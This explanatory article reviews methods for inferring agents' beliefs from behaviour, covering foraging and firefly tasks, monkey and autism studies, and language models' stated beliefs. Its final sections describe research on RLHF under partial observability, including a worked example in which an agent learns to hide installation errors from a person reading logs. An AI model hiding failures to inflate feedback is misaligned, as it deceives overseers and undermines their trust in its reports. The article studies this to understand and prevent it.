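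An alternative agent illustrates why these errors occur together. Suppose it believes that food appears in box 1 with probability 0.25 per step and disappears with probability 0.05. For box 2, the probabilities are 0.1875 and 0.0425. Without colours, its beliefs are always exactly 1.25 times the original agent's. If its costs, resting reward and temperature are also 1.25 times as large, all its action values are too, so the two agents behave identically, as the two lever-pulling agents did.

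The colours break this tie because Bayes' rule doesn't preserve the ratio. If the original agent has a belief of 0.4 and the rival 0.5, seeing the reddest colour raises their beliefs to 0.80 and 0.86. If both considered only the next reward, the original agent would then press rather than do nothing 93 per cent of the time and the rival 87 per cent. The KL divergence between these choice probabilities is 0.014, so an observer would typically need about 220 such decisions to favour the right agent by 20 to 1, or fewer if the colours were more reliable.

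### Correlated beliefs

The main evidence that the method recovers beliefs is a plot showing that estimated beliefs correlate strongly with true ones. Wu and colleagues give no coefficient. Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence, because the rival agent's beliefs have a correlation of 1 with the original agent's even though each is 25 per cent too high.

Errors can also pull every estimate towards the middle, as when an uncertain observer averages over several possible beliefs. In the next example, the agent opens a box only if its belief is above 0.7.

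| Agent's belief | Estimated belief | KL divergence | Agent opens the box | Estimate predicts opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.092 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.092 | Yes | No |

The correlation is again 1, but an observer using these estimates would never expect the agent to open anything. The average KL divergence, 0.061, reflects this error.

KL divergence ignores the agent's decision threshold. Estimating a belief of 0.71 as 0.69 gives a divergence of only 0.001 but predicts the wrong decision, while estimating 0.8 as 0.99 gives 0.43 and predicts the right one. For an agent with a sharp threshold, it makes sense to also report the share of decisions predicted correctly.

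A high correlation is also easy to achieve in this task. The agent and the observer see the same colours and openings, so any reasonable beliefs rise and fall together. Without colours, beliefs based on the real rates have a correlation of 0.99 with the agent's beliefs over the ten steps after an opening. An observer who didn't know the agent was mistaken would therefore get an almost perfect correlation. The method's correlation or KL divergence would be more informative if reported alongside this naive observer's score.

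### Reproducing the agent's behaviour

Wu and colleagues then simulated a second agent with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original and spent similar shares of its time at the three locations. The waits between button presses and between journeys also had similar distributions.

So slightly wrong parameters can still reproduce the agent's habits, which is enough to simulate similar behaviour in the same task. But reproducing the habits is weak evidence that the parameters are right, since the rival agent would match all four statistics exactly in a task without colours. The statistics also leave out what the agent had seen before each action, so an agent that ignored the colours and pressed after randomly drawn waits could produce the same distribution of waits.

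Changing the task is a stronger test. If the boxes became transparent, both agents would know when food was there. If they considered only the next reward, the original agent would press rather than do nothing 97 per cent of the time when it saw food. The rival would do so 92 per cent of the time, because it has a larger penalty for pressing and no longer has inflated beliefs to offset it.

### Fireflies and private observations

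An animal's senses add noise that experimenters cannot record. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended the method to handle this noise and continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. In their task, a target called a firefly blinks briefly on a virtual plain. The agent must steer to it and stop nearby, judging its own speed from the flow of the ground texture. With no landmarks, it must track both its position and its uncertainty about that position.

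The observer sees the agent's true position and steering but not what the agent perceived. Kwon and colleagues first trained one neural network to act well under any combination of parameters, so they didn't have to solve the task again for every set they tried. They then looked for the parameters that best explained the steering, averaging over 50 simulated versions of what the agent might have perceived.

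With 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 time points, the estimated parameters were close to the true ones. The plot includes the line of equality, so any consistent bias would be visible. The paper evaluates only the parameters, not the recovered beliefs. Even perfect parameters wouldn't give exact beliefs here, because the observer can learn about the agent's private misperceptions only from how it steers afterward.

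### Monkeys and people

*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024) describes two macaques doing a real version of the two-box task. Food became available after a random delay that averaged 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the box and the block of trials, and stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. After a 10-second wait, the chance of food was 63 per cent with the shortest mean delay and 28 per cent with the longest.

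The researchers couldn't measure what the monkeys believed, so they used the waiting time and the recent share of rewards from each box as stand-ins. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.92 with the fraction of presses that earned food. That figure comes from groups of 50 presses, which averages out most of the luck, so waiting time predicts whether a single press earns food much less well. The correlation shows only that waiting time was informative, not that the monkeys knew it was.

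The monkeys' reactions to unrewarded presses are better evidence of their beliefs. After a short wait, their next wait was 10 per cent longer if the press went unrewarded than if it was rewarded. After a long wait, the difference was 42 per cent, as if they had expected more from waiting longer. Shahidi and colleagues also found that estimates of these variables decoded from the prefrontal cortex predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true values did. Brain activity can therefore be used to check inferred beliefs without relying on the fitted behaviour alone. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), the journal version of the 2018 study, develops this idea with simulated neural data.

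Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, applied inverse rational control to monkeys in the firefly task. Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, applied it to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The fitted models reproduced both groups' behaviour. No single parameter clearly separated the groups, but a weighted combination of parameters separated them better. The parameter with the largest weight was how much people believed the joystick turned them.

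These results are tentative. The weights were chosen to separate these 39 people, so some separation would be likely even if the parameters were meaningless. Under the model, the autistic participants also seem to have underestimated how fast they turned and found moving the joystick less costly. Either difference alone could make someone steer harder, so this may be another case where different combinations of belief and cost produce the same behavior. A parameter recovery test with values like the fitted ones would show how well the method can separate the two.

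### Beliefs that language models state

Researchers can ask a language model what it believes about a hidden card, or try to read the belief from its internal activity. The usual score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, it equals the absolute difference between the probabilities assigned to either outcome, so a belief of 0.6 is 0.2 away from one of 0.8.

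*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares several models' stated beliefs in card games with the beliefs a player would have in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, and reports a distance of 0.25 to 0.29. This distance measures how accurate the beliefs are rather than how well an observer has recovered them, because the standard is an ideal player's belief and not the model's own. The models' actions were only 5 to 24 per cent of the way from chance to full consistency with their stated beliefs, so a stated belief may be poor evidence of the belief behind an action.

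The study avoids a common calibration score that groups similar predictions and compares each group's average with the results, because errors can cancel within a group. If a model predicts 0.7 twice when the correct values are 0.5 and 0.9, its average is correct even though each prediction is off by 0.2.

Bad beliefs also don't always show in a model's results. In a game tested in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), one model was right in only 1 of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence, but a model with this problem can still win.

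*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores beliefs about an opponent's strategy by total variation and beliefs about a secret card or word by accuracy. Under accuracy, 51 per cent confidence in the right card gets the same score as 99 per cent. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) fits a linear regression from a small model's 64 internal values to the ideal beliefs, and finds a close match. Like a correlation, the fit ignores shifts and changes of scale. It shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

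### When the person giving feedback can't see everything

Errors about beliefs also lead to errors about rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of trajectories, and a system infers a reward from the choices and trains an agent on it. The standard method assumes that the person sees everything the agent does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the person sees only part of it and relies on beliefs about the rest.

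In one example, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can show error messages, hide them or skip the installation, so an empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. Suppose success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. The installation works half the time. The person believes half of empty logs are hidden failures, so they value an empty log at −3.

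| Agent's choice | True expected value | Value that RLHF learns |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 |

The agent learns to hide errors. A more suspicious person can cause the opposite problem. If the installation works only 10 per cent of the time and the person believes an empty log hides a failure 90 per cent of the time, skipping the installation is best, but it looks worse to the person. Its learned value is −5.4, compared with −3.9 for installing and showing errors, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail. These values lead to the same choices that standard RLHF made in Lang and colleagues' experiments on this example.

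They call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the observations contain no randomness, an agent that is optimal under the learned values but not the true ones must show at least one of these problems relative to an agent that is optimal under the true values but not the learned ones.

A system that knows the person's beliefs can do better, but may still be unable to tell which values are correct. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. From the feedback, the system can therefore learn only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If the person thinks they are equally likely, a value of 6 for both fits the feedback as well as 2 for an honest success and 10 for a success with hiding switched on. The second pair of values would make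 hiding the better policy.

Standard RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of four tests, while the version that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the answer.

Where there is no ambiguity, they prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The size of the error in the values depends on how much the person's beliefs vary. Suppose success is worth 1 more than failure, and the person believes in success with probability 0.95 after one log and 0.05 after another. A system that assumes 0.925 and 0.075 infers a value of 1.06. If the person's beliefs are 0.55 and 0.45, errors of the same size, from assuming 0.525 and 0.475, give a value of 2. The perfectly correlated estimates from the foraging example lead to an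 even larger error, since treating beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.4 and 0.6 triples the inferred value.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the L2 error in the learned reward when a system's own belief about the hidden state is slightly wrong. Collecting more comparisons from people shrinks one part of the bound but not the part caused by the belief error.

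The belief error itself is guaranteed to stay small only if the hidden state changes quickly enough to satisfy (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1. Here κ₁ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states, and κ₂ is the smallest overlap between the observation probabilities. For box 1 in the foraging task, with the colours pictured as dots, the overlaps are 0.20 and 0.70 and the left side is about 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover even this simple task. Beliefs there may still be stable.

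*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs by a list of features, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each one is present, because nobody could write down a person's probability for every possible sequence of hidden events in a realistic task. The paper cites an early experiment in which people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. If everyone who sees the hand near the ball believes it is also grasping it, their feedback reveals the combined value of being near and grasping, but not the value of each. A side view that shows the gap between the hand and the ball would make it possible to separate the two values.

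Lang and Forré prove that the system can use a different list of features from the person's own if that list can represent every set of values and feedback that the person's list allows, and if the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a list from the internal features of a large AI model, but haven't tested the idea.
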